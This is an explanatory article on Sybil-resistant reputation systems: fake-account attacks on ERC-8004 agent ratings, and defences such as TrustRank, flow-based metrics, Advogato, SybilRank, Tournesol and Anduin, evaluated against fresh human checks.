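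Sharing a funder doesn't prove that two accounts belong to the same person, since two strangers could have received their first funds from the same exchange. An attacker could also avoid this test by funding each account from a different source. The percentages are therefore estimates of coordinated reviewing, not counts of proven fakes.

The flagged reviewers' behaviour is further evidence. One source on BNB Smart Chain funded 20 reviewers who submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in one day. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers who shared a funder submitted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

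On Base, one operator used a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100 each, and 79 of the 80 did nothing else. The main flagging rule ignores funding from smart contracts, so it would not have linked these accounts through that payment. Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing the payments back to the person or program operating the contract.

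### The price of a reputation

With an ordinary average, one extreme rating can outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ by submitting a single rating of

$$(n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero, and ERC-8004 allows far lower scores.

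Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this trick, but an attacker could still submit several perfect ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four scores of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many perfect ratings the agents in their data would need, using only ratings that appeared to be on a 100-point scale. The median agent on each chain needed one to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

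The median cost of faking a reputation was therefore the cost of one rating, which ranged from about a quarter of a cent on Base to five and a half cents on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues could trace payments to some agents on Base, and the median total these agents had received was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there. A better score might not earn an attacker that much, but a small fraction of it would be enough to make a profit.

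In EigenTrust, an attacker can get a trust score above zero only with a positive rating from an account that trust from the seeds has already reached. New accounts can't provide that rating, however many the attacker creates, so the attacker has to upload some good files to earn it. In ERC-8004's basic average, a new account's rating counts as much as any other, so the attacker pays only the transaction fee.

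The reviewers' motives aren't always clear. Among Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points, as we would expect if people were promoting their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no address for a registration file, so reviewers had no description of what those agents did. Many of these ratings may come from automated programs that rate everything they find, rather than from people trying to promote or damage a particular agent.

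Removing the flagged ratings leaves 6,036 of the 34,461 rated agents, about 18%, with any rating. Most of these are on Base, but on Ethereum 84% of rated agents keep a rating, by far the highest proportion. Xiong and colleagues call the remaining feedback valid, meaning only that their test did not flag it. Nobody has checked whether those reviewers used the agents they rated. A claimed proof of payment is weak evidence of use, because ERC-8004 doesn't verify it. On Base, flagged reviewers gave 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof, the same percentage as for ratings with no evidence.

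## Designs that limit what an attacker can gain

Replacing ERC-8004's basic average with a more sophisticated formula would not stop Sybil attacks if the formula still treated all accounts alike. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no such formula can resist Sybil attacks.

### Why a measure needs a fixed starting point

A reputation measure is symmetric if an account's score depends only on the pattern of links around it, so that two accounts that swap places in the network also swap scores. Ordinary PageRank is symmetric.

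The proof relies on an attacker's ability to copy the entire network. Suppose Eve's account ranks below Ann's. Eve creates a fake version of every account and links the fakes to one another exactly as the real accounts are linked. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric measure must give the fake Ann the same score as the real one. Eve now owns an account that ranks as high as Ann's, although no honest person has vouched for it. The attack works against any symmetric measure that ever ranks one account above another.

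The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem. No symmetric measure can always stop attackers like Eve from climbing the ranking, even if each can add only one extra account.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) uses the same doubled web to show how much a spammer can gain. If the scores add up to 1, at least one half of the doubled web must hold 0.5 or more. An algorithm without a list of trusted pages can't tell which half is real, so a spammer could hold half the total score without capturing a single real page.

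A fixed seed breaks the tie because it is in the real half, and if no link leads from there to the copy, the fake Ann scores zero. This requires an honest seed that Eve can't replace with her own. The measure also must not let her gain by rearranging the trust she receives. Cheng and Friedman set out conditions for measures built from paths or flows that start at the seed. Broadly, a path's value must not rise when the path is made longer or split between several identities.

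The random walk behind TrustRank doesn't fully meet this standard, because one helper page raises the score of a spammer's target page from 0.85F to 3.1F, where F is the trust arriving over the attack edges. But Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that if a spammer takes over pages with a combined score of x, the combined score of all the spammer's pages is at most about x/(1−α), or 6.7x when α is 0.85. This limit holds even if the spammer knows the algorithm. Many reputation systems have no such guarantee and depend partly on keeping their algorithms secret, as Christiano (2016) points out in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*.

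### Trust as a flow through pipes

Another way to measure trust is to treat each link as a pipe with a limited capacity. An account's score is the maximum flow, which is the most trust that can reach it from the seed through all the pipes at once. Suppose Ann is the seed, Eve is an attacker, and Ben, Cara and Finn are honest.

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Ann to Ben | 6 |
| Ann to Cara | 4 |
| Ben to Finn | 3 |
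| Cara to Finn | 2 |
| Ben to Eve (attack edge) | 1 |
| Cara to Eve (attack edge) | 2 |

Finn scores 5, 3 through Ben and 2 through Cara. Eve scores 3. She can create a thousand fake accounts and join them with pipes of capacity 1,000,000, but any flow that reaches them must pass through the two attack edges, which together carry at most 3. In general, the maximum flow to an account equals the capacity of the minimum cut, which is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate the account from the seed. Honest people set the capacities of the pipes up to and including the attack edges, so Eve can raise her score only by persuading them to trust her more.

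Loiseau calls this kind of measure value-sybilproof, because fake accounts can't raise Eve's score. They can still improve her rank. Suppose Ann trusts Eve at 3 and Gus at 2, and Eve trusts Gus at 2. Gus gets 2 directly from Ann and 2 through Eve, so he scores 4 and outranks Eve, who scores 3. If Eve shifts her trust from Gus to a new account that nobody else trusts, Gus drops to 2 and Eve, still at 3, overtakes him.

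A method called PathRank also prevents this by ranking people by their shortest path from the seed. Anyone whose shortest path runs through Eve already ranks below her, so she gains nothing by cutting them off. The distance rankings in Google's patents use the same principle when they count only the nearest seed.

A worse problem with maximum flow is that it caps each account's score separately, so each of Eve's thousand fake accounts can score 3. A website that admits anyone who scores at least 3 would admit all of them.

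Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, argues that any metric that judges accounts one at a time has this weakness, provided that extra links never count against anyone. The attacker finds an accepted account that only a few others vouch for, say two, then takes over those two and uses them to vouch for a fake. The fake now has the same support as the honest account, so the metric has to accept it. The attacker can use the same two accounts to vouch for any number of other fakes.

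### Advogato's shared supply

Levien's solution was to judge all accounts together, so that they competed for a limited supply of trust. It builds on a flow metric that Levien and Aiken (1998) proposed in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*. Levien used the new version to run Advogato, a website for free software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site ran the calculation once for each level. According to C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric*, all trust flowed from four accounts written into the software.

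Each account gets a capacity that depends on its distance from the seeds, with closer accounts getting more. It uses one unit to be accepted and can pass on the rest. An account with a capacity of 9 can therefore pass on 8 units, and one with a capacity of 3 can pass on 2. If an attacker tricks only the second person into certifying a fake, at most two fakes get in, whether the attacker has created ten or ten million. In general, the number of bad accounts accepted is at most

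$$\sum_{x} (c_x - 1)$$

where the sum runs over the honest people who have certified a bad account and c_x is the capacity of each one's account.

This protection can also keep out honest people. If someone with two units to pass on certifies three genuine newcomers, and nobody else certifies them, one has to wait to be accepted. A new certification can also displace someone who was already accepted. Levien gives up the rule that extra links never hurt, because keeping it would allow the same attack that works against metrics that judge accounts separately.

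In *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman found a flaw in the proof. The formula uses capacities after the attack, but an attacker can change them. The attacker tricks one important member, which is hard, and many unimportant ones, which is easy, then gets the important member to certify the others. This brings the others closer to the seeds and raises their capacities. The attacker's gain can grow with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort could quadruple the gain.

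A commenter objected that the attacker might be able to make people certify only bad accounts, not one another. Ruderman replied that the important member could certify one of the attacker's accounts, which would then certify the easy victims. The commenter conceded that this takes at most four times as much effort. PageRank doesn't have this problem, because its limit on the attacker's gain depends on the captured pages' scores before the attack.

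Advogato seems to have worked well in practice. Levien reports that after about 18 months it had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling, which he calls strong anecdotal evidence. But nobody ran a similar site without the metric for comparison, and a forum for free software developers may not have been much of a target. His later chapter, *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, concludes that the metrics met their goals but that a real site has to match the assumptions behind them.

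Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, aim to tolerate Sybil identities rather than keep them all out. *Web3Recommend* (2023), which uses MeritRank, writes the requirement as

$$\lim_{|S|\to\infty} \frac{\text{profit from the attack}}{\text{cost of the attack}} \le c$$

where S is the set of Sybil identities and c is a constant. Ruderman's attack violates the spirit of this rule, because its return keeps improving as the attacker spends more. One of MeritRank's safeguards reduces the trust of accounts that connect to the rest of the network only through a single bridge, as Sybil groups often do. An honest newcomer with one sponsor is in the same position.

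### Looking for a thin connection

Friendships in a social network can also help expose fake accounts. An attacker can create any number of fakes and make them all friends with one another, but persuading real people to accept friend requests is harder. The fakes should therefore form a tightly connected group with few links to the rest of the network. SybilGuard (2006), SybilLimit (2008) and SybilRank (2012) all rely on this pattern and on honest accounts being well connected to one another.

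In SybilGuard, accounts trace long random routes through the friendship network, and a user checks a stranger by seeing whether their routes cross. Two honest users' routes usually cross, while a fake's route tends to stay among the fakes. In a network of n honest accounts, SybilGuard accepts up to roughly √n log n fakes for each attack edge. SybilLimit cuts this to roughly log n by using many short routes instead of a few long ones. SybilLimit reports letting in about 200 times fewer fakes than SybilGuard in a network of a million accounts.

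SybilRank, the system from Cao and colleagues, spreads trust from seeds as TrustRank does, but along friendships and without restarts. It stops after about log n rounds, which is long enough for trust to spread through the honest region but too short for much of it to leak out. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts don't score higher just for being popular.

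Suppose ten honest accounts are all friends with one another, ten fake accounts are all friends with one another, and a single friendship joins the two groups. Trust starts at an honest account that isn't part of that friendship. After four rounds, the fakes hold about 3% of the trust. If the calculation ran forever, they would hold half.

Now suppose the second group is ten real people in another town, one of whom has a cousin in the first group. The calculation is the same, so they also get 3%. Viswanath, Post and colleagues raised this problem in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010). They found that the defences of the time, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, in effect rank accounts by how tightly they connect to the seed's own community, and that an ordinary community-detection algorithm could do about as well. The defences therefore risk rejecting honest people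 in other communities. They are also weak against an attacker who befriends people close to the seed and becomes part of its community.

Cao and colleagues recommend putting seeds in every community, which helps with the first problem. Gong and colleagues likewise find that SybilBelief needs one labelled account per community. But the operator has to know what the communities are and must not put a seed in a fake one.

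The assumption that fakes have few honest friends holds on some networks but not on others. Gong and colleagues cite research that found it did not hold on RenRen, then China's largest social network. It did hold on Tuenti, a Spanish network that people joined by invitation. Gong and colleagues suggest that operators could use stronger evidence of trust than a friendship, such as how often two people interact. But even a well-connected group of honest people has some poorly connected members at its edge. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a result by Schoenebeck and colleagues that attacks there can defeat methods that look for few links between fake and honest accounts.

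Alvisi et al., in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, accept the criticism and change the goal from classifying every account to listing accounts that a given honest user can safely deal with. Their algorithm builds this list using community detection, and the computation required depends on the length of the list rather than the size of the network. The algorithm doesn't try to find honest strangers, so they don't appear on the list. Alvisi et al. also acknowledge that real social networks still don't fully meet the assumptions their guarantees need.

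### A limit on each person's influence

EigenTrust puts no fixed limit on how much trust one peer can collect, so an attacker who captures a very popular peer can redirect a lot of trust. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) adds such a limit in an algorithm called LipschiTrust. The algorithm runs on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones should be recommended more widely.

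Tournesol's seeds are users with email addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as those ending in @who.int. Other users can gain trust when someone vouches for them. The score of user u is

$$t_u = \min\left(1,\; s_u + \beta \sum_{v \to u} \frac{t_v}{5 + m_v}\right)$$

where s_u is 1 for a seed and 0 for anyone else, the sum runs over everyone who has vouched for u, and m_v is the number of people v has vouched for. Tournesol sets β, which does the job of the damping factor, to 0.8.

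The 5 represents five imaginary people everybody vouches for. Because of them, vouching for a second person only lowers the first person's share of trust from 1/6 to 1/7. Without them, it would halve that share, and people might be reluctant to do it.

The theorem compares the scores with what they would be if user u had vouched for nobody, which we can write as t⁻ᵘ. Adding up the changes across all users gives

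$$\lVert t - t^{-u} \rVert_1 \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\; t_u^{-u}$$

The users whom u vouches for gain at most β times u's trust in total. The users they vouch for gain at most β² times u's trust, and so on, so all these gains add up to at most β/(1−β) times u's trust. When β is 0.8, this limit is 4 times u's trust. Since no score can exceed 1, no user can then add more than 4 units of trust to the network, even with a million fake accounts.

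The multiplier has the same form as the 5.7F for TrustRank, with β in place of α. The improvement comes from the cap of 1, which limits what the multiplier applies to. More fake accounts bring an attacker closer to the limit. A fully trusted user can give about 0.6 units in total to five fakes that all vouch for one another, and 3.9 to 1,000 such fakes.

The theorem limits how much each user can add, so ten corrupt users could add up to 40 units. But it doesn't limit how many seeds one person can obtain. In TrustRank, the seeds share a fixed amount of trust, but on Tournesol each seed gets a full unit. If an organisation with an approved domain hands out email addresses carelessly, one person could collect hundreds of seeds.

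Tournesol also gives untrusted users some influence, as EigenTrust does with its 10% allowance, but limits the total. On each video, the voting power users get beyond their trust scores can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of the people who rated it. If that combined trust is 30, untrusted users can have at most five votes between them, whether there are ten of them or 10,000.

### Perfectly safe and useless

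Farach-Colton and colleagues describe SuperTrust, an algorithm that no spammer can exploit. It scores the pages on the trusted list and gives every other page zero. They show that only algorithms of this kind are completely safe, because attackers can exploit any method that provides information about pages nobody has checked.

They also try to make seeded rankings more useful while keeping most of the protection. A walk that always restarts at one seed gives that seed a score of at least 0.15, which is far too high for almost any page on a large web. They instead run a separate walk from each of several seeds, take each page's lowest score and rescale the results. A page then scores well only if it scores well in every walk, so a seed can no longer rank first just because one walk restarts there.

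With k seeds, this weakens the guarantee against spam by a factor of at most about 3k. But for a web of 31 million sites, the accuracy guarantee requires restarts on fewer than one step in 5,000, even if trust spreads through the network as fast as possible. With restarts that rare, the ceiling on a spammer's gain rises from 6.7 times the captured score to more than 5,000 times, so no single value of α makes both guarantees useful. These are worst-case figures, and the method may do much better on a real web.

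### Anduin and the buyer's own history

Anduin, a rating system for AI agents that buy online services, provides measurements of both sides of this trade-off. For the paper *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected data on 66 million payments made through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. The payments were made over 157 days, from March to August 2026, and totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

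Anduin uses the providers each buyer has already paid as that buyer's seeds, so it has no central seed list. To rate a new provider, Anduin looks for other customers of the buyer's known providers who have also paid the new one. Trust flows from the buyer to a known provider, then to a fellow customer, then to the new provider. The amounts paid set the capacities of these links.

Ramji and colleagues assume that attackers can create as many fake buyers and providers as they like and move money among them for only a transaction fee, but don't control any provider the buyer already uses. A fake buyer therefore has to pay one of those providers real money to carry any trust. If an attacker spends m dollars this way, the rating of the attacker's service can't exceed m, however many fake buyers the attacker creates.

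The proof also holds only if no honest customer has paid the attacker's service. A provider that gives good service for a while before cheating would get around this, much like the part-time cheats in the EigenTrust simulations. Attacks may also cost less than they appear to, because the money attackers spend at honest providers buys real services they might be able to use.

Ramji and colleagues tested three versions of the flow. Suppose a buyer has spent $4 at a known provider. One other customer has paid $8 each to that provider and a new one, and another has paid $1 to each.

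- Strict flow gives the new provider a rating of 4, because only $4 of trust can leave the buyer.
- Summed flow gives each fellow customer a separate $4 allowance. The first carries 4 and the second carries 1, so the rating is 5.
- Amplified flow pools the two allowances into $8, and the first customer can use more than half of it. The rating is 8.

Strict flow often leaves providers tied, because any provider with enough support gets the buyer's full $4, however much more support it has. Such ties affected 78% of buyers.

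To measure usefulness, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 paid an established provider they had not used before. These buyers had an average of 381 candidates to choose from. To measure resistance to attack, they added an attacker's service to the data and calculated the least it would have to spend to reach the top of the lists of all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total.

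| Method | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

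Amplified flow reaches 23.6% if it uses the logarithm of the amounts paid, but Ramji and colleagues calculated the attack costs only for the version in the table. Both versions are about as accurate as collaborative filtering, the standard "customers like you also bought" method. However, manipulating the version in the table costs 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for collaborative filtering.

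Strict flow limits ratings most tightly, yet first place is easier to capture under strict flow than under amplified flow, because the limit also holds down the ratings of the honest providers an attacker has to beat. Relaxing the limit made the ranking more accurate and first place harder to capture. The order reverses for a place in the top 25, which is hardest to capture under strict flow. The best choice therefore depends on whether an agent takes the first result or considers a longer list.

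Some targets are also much cheaper than the 20% average. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291 under amplified flow, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending. Under collaborative filtering, it would cost $1.86.

The accuracy figures measure how well Anduin predicts what buyers will do, not how well it finds good providers. If many buyers go on to pay a bad service, a method that predicts this scores well. The 813 buyers are also unusual, since more than 97% of the original buyers made no payments in the following month. A buyer with no history gets no ratings from Anduin.

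### Ranking by reputation and capping the loss

TraceRank, an earlier proposal for x402 described in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025), takes its seeds from outside the payment records. It would give accounts a starting reputation based on evidence such as trading performance or social network activity. A service's score depends on the reputations of its customers. In the paper's example, a spam service has 10,000 payments from new accounts and a background-check service has 50 payments from experienced traders. The spam service gets nothing, because its customers have no reputation to pass on.

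But TraceRank averages the customers' reputations, weighted by the size and age of their payments, so customers don't divide their trust among the services they pay. An attacker who takes over one reputable account could use it to pay 1,000 fake services, and each would get as high a score as if it were the only one. Fixed-supply methods such as TrustRank and Advogato prevent this.

Averaging also lets an attacker sabotage a service. If the 50 traders paid $100 each, an attacker could halve the background-check service's score by sending it about 333 one-dollar payments from new accounts. Shi and Joo report no experiments, so it is unclear how well TraceRank would work on real payments.

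*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money an agent can lose by giving each trust link a capacity in money. A payment goes through only if the links from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity to cover it. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. A bad review destroys the reserved capacity, while a good one releases it and adds a new direct link with a capacity equal to the payment. If honest agents have two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of $10, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit.

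The seeds are a set of honest agents called TrustRoots. A new provider can buy a link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so an attacker who pays $5 for a link and immediately cheats someone out of $5 only breaks even. But if the attacker first gives a $5 customer good service and the customer reports it, the attacker's capacity rises to $10, and they can then cheat customers out of more than the fee.

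Checking and recording a typical payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum. The median x402 payment is one cent, so this protection would cost at least four times what the buyer could lose.

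## Testing whether the scores match fresh human checks

A system can limit what attackers gain and still give high scores to bad items. To test for this, people have to check a new sample of items and compare their verdicts with the scores. The sample should leave out the seeds and everything else that people checked while choosing them, because those verdicts have already influenced the scores. It also helps to divide the ranking into bands and draw some items from each, since a purely random sample of the web would consist mostly of tiny sites that hardly anyone visits.

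### Counting the mistakes

Gyöngyi and colleagues use three measures. Pairwise orderedness is the share of pairs that the scores don't put in the wrong order. A pair is in the wrong order if a bad item scores at least as high as a good one. Precision is the share of items above a cut-off score that are good, and recall is the share of all good items that are above it.

In the original seven-page web, pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are bad. TrustRank gives them scores of 0, 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.05, in order. Page 1 scores below all three bad pages and page 3 scores below page 5, which makes four mistakes among 21 pairs. With a cut-off of 0.10, pages 2, 3, 4 and 5 pass, and three of those four are good.

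But a person had already checked pages 2, 4 and 5 to choose the seeds. Only pages 1, 3, 6 and 7 provide a fresh test, and on those the results look different:

| Measure | All seven pages | Four fresh pages |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise orderedness | 17/21 = 0.81 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Good-bad pairs in the right order | 8/12 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Precision above 0.10 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Recall above 0.10 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

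On the fresh pages, TrustRank orders good and bad pages no better than chance. Pairwise orderedness partly hides this because it counts two good pages or two bad pages as correctly ordered whatever their scores. Later studies often instead use the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random good item scores higher than a random bad one.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose someone checks n random items from a large band and finds nothing bad. If a share p of the band is bad, the chance of this happening is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

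$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean checks, we can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the band is bad. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25 hours, whether the band contains 10,000 items or ten million. If the sample contains one bad item, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

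An auditor could apply this rule to bands of distance from the seeds to decide how far to trust the method. Here is an invented example in which the auditor will accept a band if less than 2% of it is bad:

| Links from the nearest seed | Items checked | Bad items found | 95% upper limit on the bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 6 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 5.0% |

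The auditor would accept the first two bands and reject the third. The fourth band's 60 checks were all clean, but that is too few to support a 2% limit. Another 90 clean checks would be enough.

Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with four bands there is up to a 20% chance that at least one is wrong. Using 4.4/n for a clean band, with similar increases for the others, would bring the overall risk back to 5%. The rule covers only the faults that the checker can recognise. If the checker approves every honey pot, 300 clean checks can't be used to estimate how many honey pots the band contains.

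### The TrustRank experiment

To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted the 31 million AltaVista sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 bands, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The first band contained 86 sites, the second contained 665, and the last contained five million. They drew 50 sites at random from each band, 1,000 in all.

They could not use 252 of the 1,000 sites. Of those, 96 no longer existed, 56 were empty, 35 were duplicates of sites better known under another name, and 22 hosted too many people's personal pages to be judged as a whole. The remaining 43 were mostly East Asian sites that the checker could not evaluate. Of the 748 usable sites, 613 were good and 135 were spam. The good ones included 13 advertising sites that had little useful content but showed no sign of spamming.

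Gyöngyi and colleagues then divided the TrustRank list into bands the same sizes as the PageRank bands. Nearly 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second band were spam, rising to 50% in the ninth and tenth. TrustRank's top five bands contained almost no spam. Spam sites from PageRank's second band fell seven bands on average under TrustRank, while good sites mostly stayed near their original positions.

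This is good evidence that TrustRank cleared spam from the top of the ranking, but the 3/n rule doesn't strictly apply. Gyöngyi and colleagues drew their sample by PageRank band, so a spam site with low PageRank and high TrustRank was unlikely to be sampled. An auditor who wanted a limit on the spam in TrustRank's top five bands would have to draw a random sample from those bands.

The other measures are less impressive than they first appear. TrustRank's pairwise orderedness was about 0.95 for the 500 sample sites with the highest PageRank, and it beat PageRank at every sample size. But only 30% of pairs in the full sample contain one good site and one spam site, so a random order would score about 0.85. If the top 500 had the same proportion of spam, a score of 0.95 would mean TrustRank misordered about one in six of these mixed pairs.

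With the cut-off after the tenth band, precision was 0.86 and recall was 0.55. Since 82% of the sample was good, accepting every site would have given a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1. Calculating from the reported figures gives about 390 sites above the cut-off, of which 14% were spam, compared with about 22% of the sites below it. So although TrustRank's top five bands contained almost no spam, its top ten together had only a modestly lower share of spam than the rest.

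Gyöngyi checked the sample sites himself because he and his colleagues could not find an expert at a search company with time to do it. He watched such experts at work and tried to apply their methods. He and his colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias, but they report no second person's verdicts, so readers can't tell how often two careful people would disagree. Five of the sample sites had also been seed candidates, but that is too few to make much difference.

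The 13 million sites with no incoming links filled the last four bands. They all scored zero, so TrustRank could not rank them against each other. Gyöngyi and colleagues argue that this matters little for a search engine, because such sites also have the lowest possible PageRank and seldom appear near the top of the results. It would matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a new site.

EigenTrust's designers did not run a comparable test in their original paper, because they used simulations in which they chose which peers were malicious.

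### Fake accounts at Tuenti

The Spanish social network Tuenti had 14 full-time employees looking for fake accounts. They worked from users' complaints, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti's August 2011 network, which had 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They used a program to find communities, inspected four accounts in each, and used the ones that passed as seeds. Before running SybilRank, they removed friendships from accounts with an extremely large number of friends and set aside very new accounts, which can look fake because they have few friends.

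They then inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. Next, they divided the bottom million into bands of 50,000 and checked 100 random accounts from each. All 100 accounts sampled from the lowest band were fake, so by the 3/n rule, probably less than 3% of that band was genuine. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake. Above that point, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

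Tuenti's staff could review up to 350 accounts an hour. At that speed, reviewing the 200,000 lowest-scoring accounts would take about 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes. Finding the same number through complaints would take about 10,300 hours. The other 20,000 or so accounts would belong to real people, so Cao and colleagues recommend human inspection rather than automatic suspension.

The trial measured precision but not recall. Cao and colleagues estimated the number of fakes on the whole network, but Tuenti's confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing the figure, so readers can't tell what share of the fakes SybilRank missed. They report that fakes who had befriended many real users could rank high. They also had no practical way to run rival algorithms on the same accounts. The trial therefore shows that SybilRank was far better than complaints at directing inspectors to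 fakes, but not whether it was better than other algorithms.

SybilRank looked weaker in a later trial at Tuenti, which by then had more than 15 million active users. The trial compared it with Íntegro, a system that also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes (Boshmaf 2016). Íntegro's precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so where the gap was tenfold, at most 10% of the accounts SybilRank flagged could have been fake.

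### News sites and the company they keep

Journalists and rating organisations have checked thousands of news sites, so researchers can hide some of the ratings and try to predict them from the rest. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues did this with about 17,000 English-language news sites in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024). They built a network from hyperlinks in 103 million articles. Sites known to be reliable started with a value of 1 and unreliable ones with −1. They hid a fifth of the ratings at a time and predicted that a site was reliable if its final value was above zero.

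One of their two best methods passes values forward along links, much as TrustRank does, but uses bad seeds as well as good ones. On 400 sites from an earlier study, it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for always answering "reliable" and 77.0% for the better of two earlier systems, which used articles, audience data and information about each site.

Sending values backward, from a site to the sites that link to it, worked much worse. This seems to conflict with Gan and Suel's finding that a site's outgoing links are the better evidence of spam. The results may differ because even an unreliable news site often has to link to reliable ones to report the news, whereas a spam site doesn't.

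Burdisso and colleagues also tried many values for the discount that serves as α. The best values were below 0.5, so at least half the trust is lost at each link. In their network, up to a tenth of the sites served as seeds, which may have made distant evidence less useful than it would be on the web as a whole. They chose these values using the same ratings they used to evaluate the method, so the results may slightly overstate its performance.

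The study also shows that scores match human ratings more closely when the test items are among the seeds. Burdisso and colleagues compared their scores with reliability scores that journalists at the rating company NewsGuard had given to 85 sites. When the algorithm started with reliable-or-unreliable labels for those same sites, the rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. When they withheld those labels, it fell to about 0.67. PageRank, which uses no ratings, reached 0.54.

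A follow-up, *Mapping the Media Landscape* (Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues, 2024), used the same network to predict how factual each outlet's reporting was. The best method was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for always answering "high". But this was an easier test because it left out outlets with mixed ratings, which made up more than a third of those collected.

The same method predicted whether an outlet leaned left or right with 79.9% accuracy, so links also reflect similarities other than reliability. If most of the reliable seeds lean the same way politically, an honest outlet on the other side could score badly because of its politics.

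### Links compared with text

The systems that Burdisso and colleagues beat used methods from 2018 and 2020, and programs that read text have improved a lot since then. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) made a newer comparison using monthly snapshots of 45 to 51 million websites and more than a billion links. They trained neural networks to predict expert ratings of news sites and, separately, to distinguish legitimate sites from phishing, malware and misinformation sites.

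In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) linked two news sites if people shared them in the same Telegram chats more often than expected by chance, then sorted sites into reliable, questionable and unreliable.

| Test | Measure | Links | Text | Both | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burdisso and colleagues, 400 news sites | F1 (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
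| Kondrup and colleagues, expert ratings from 0 to 1 | Average error (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Kondrup and colleagues, legitimate or not | Accuracy | 69% | 73% | 83% | 53% |
| Keßler and colleagues, three classes | Accuracy | 53% | 55% | 63% | 45% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and here reliable and unreliable sites count equally. The "text" system in the first row also uses audience and site data, and the "links" system in the last row also uses how often and how suddenly people shared each site. The simple guess is the most common answer, or the average for the expert ratings.

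With newer text models, text alone does slightly better than links alone, and combining the two does better than either. The gain is largest in the third row, but about 98% of those labels come from lists made for detecting phishing, so it is weak evidence about news. Links alone produced some much larger individual errors, possibly because some sites have few links. The largest error in predicting an expert rating was 0.76 using links and 0.51 using text.

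Kondrup and colleagues also tested whether a program trained in one month would still work in the next. With links alone, accuracy fell from 73.0% in October 2024 to 47.5% in November, about the same as a coin toss. With text alone, it rose slightly, from 71.9% to 73.3%. They attribute the drop to changes in the web, since only 19% of the links they saw over three months were present in all three. But their links-only program gave each site random starting numbers, and it may have learned patterns in those numbers that no longer applied a month later. TrustRank avoids that particular problem because it recalculates every score from the seeds.

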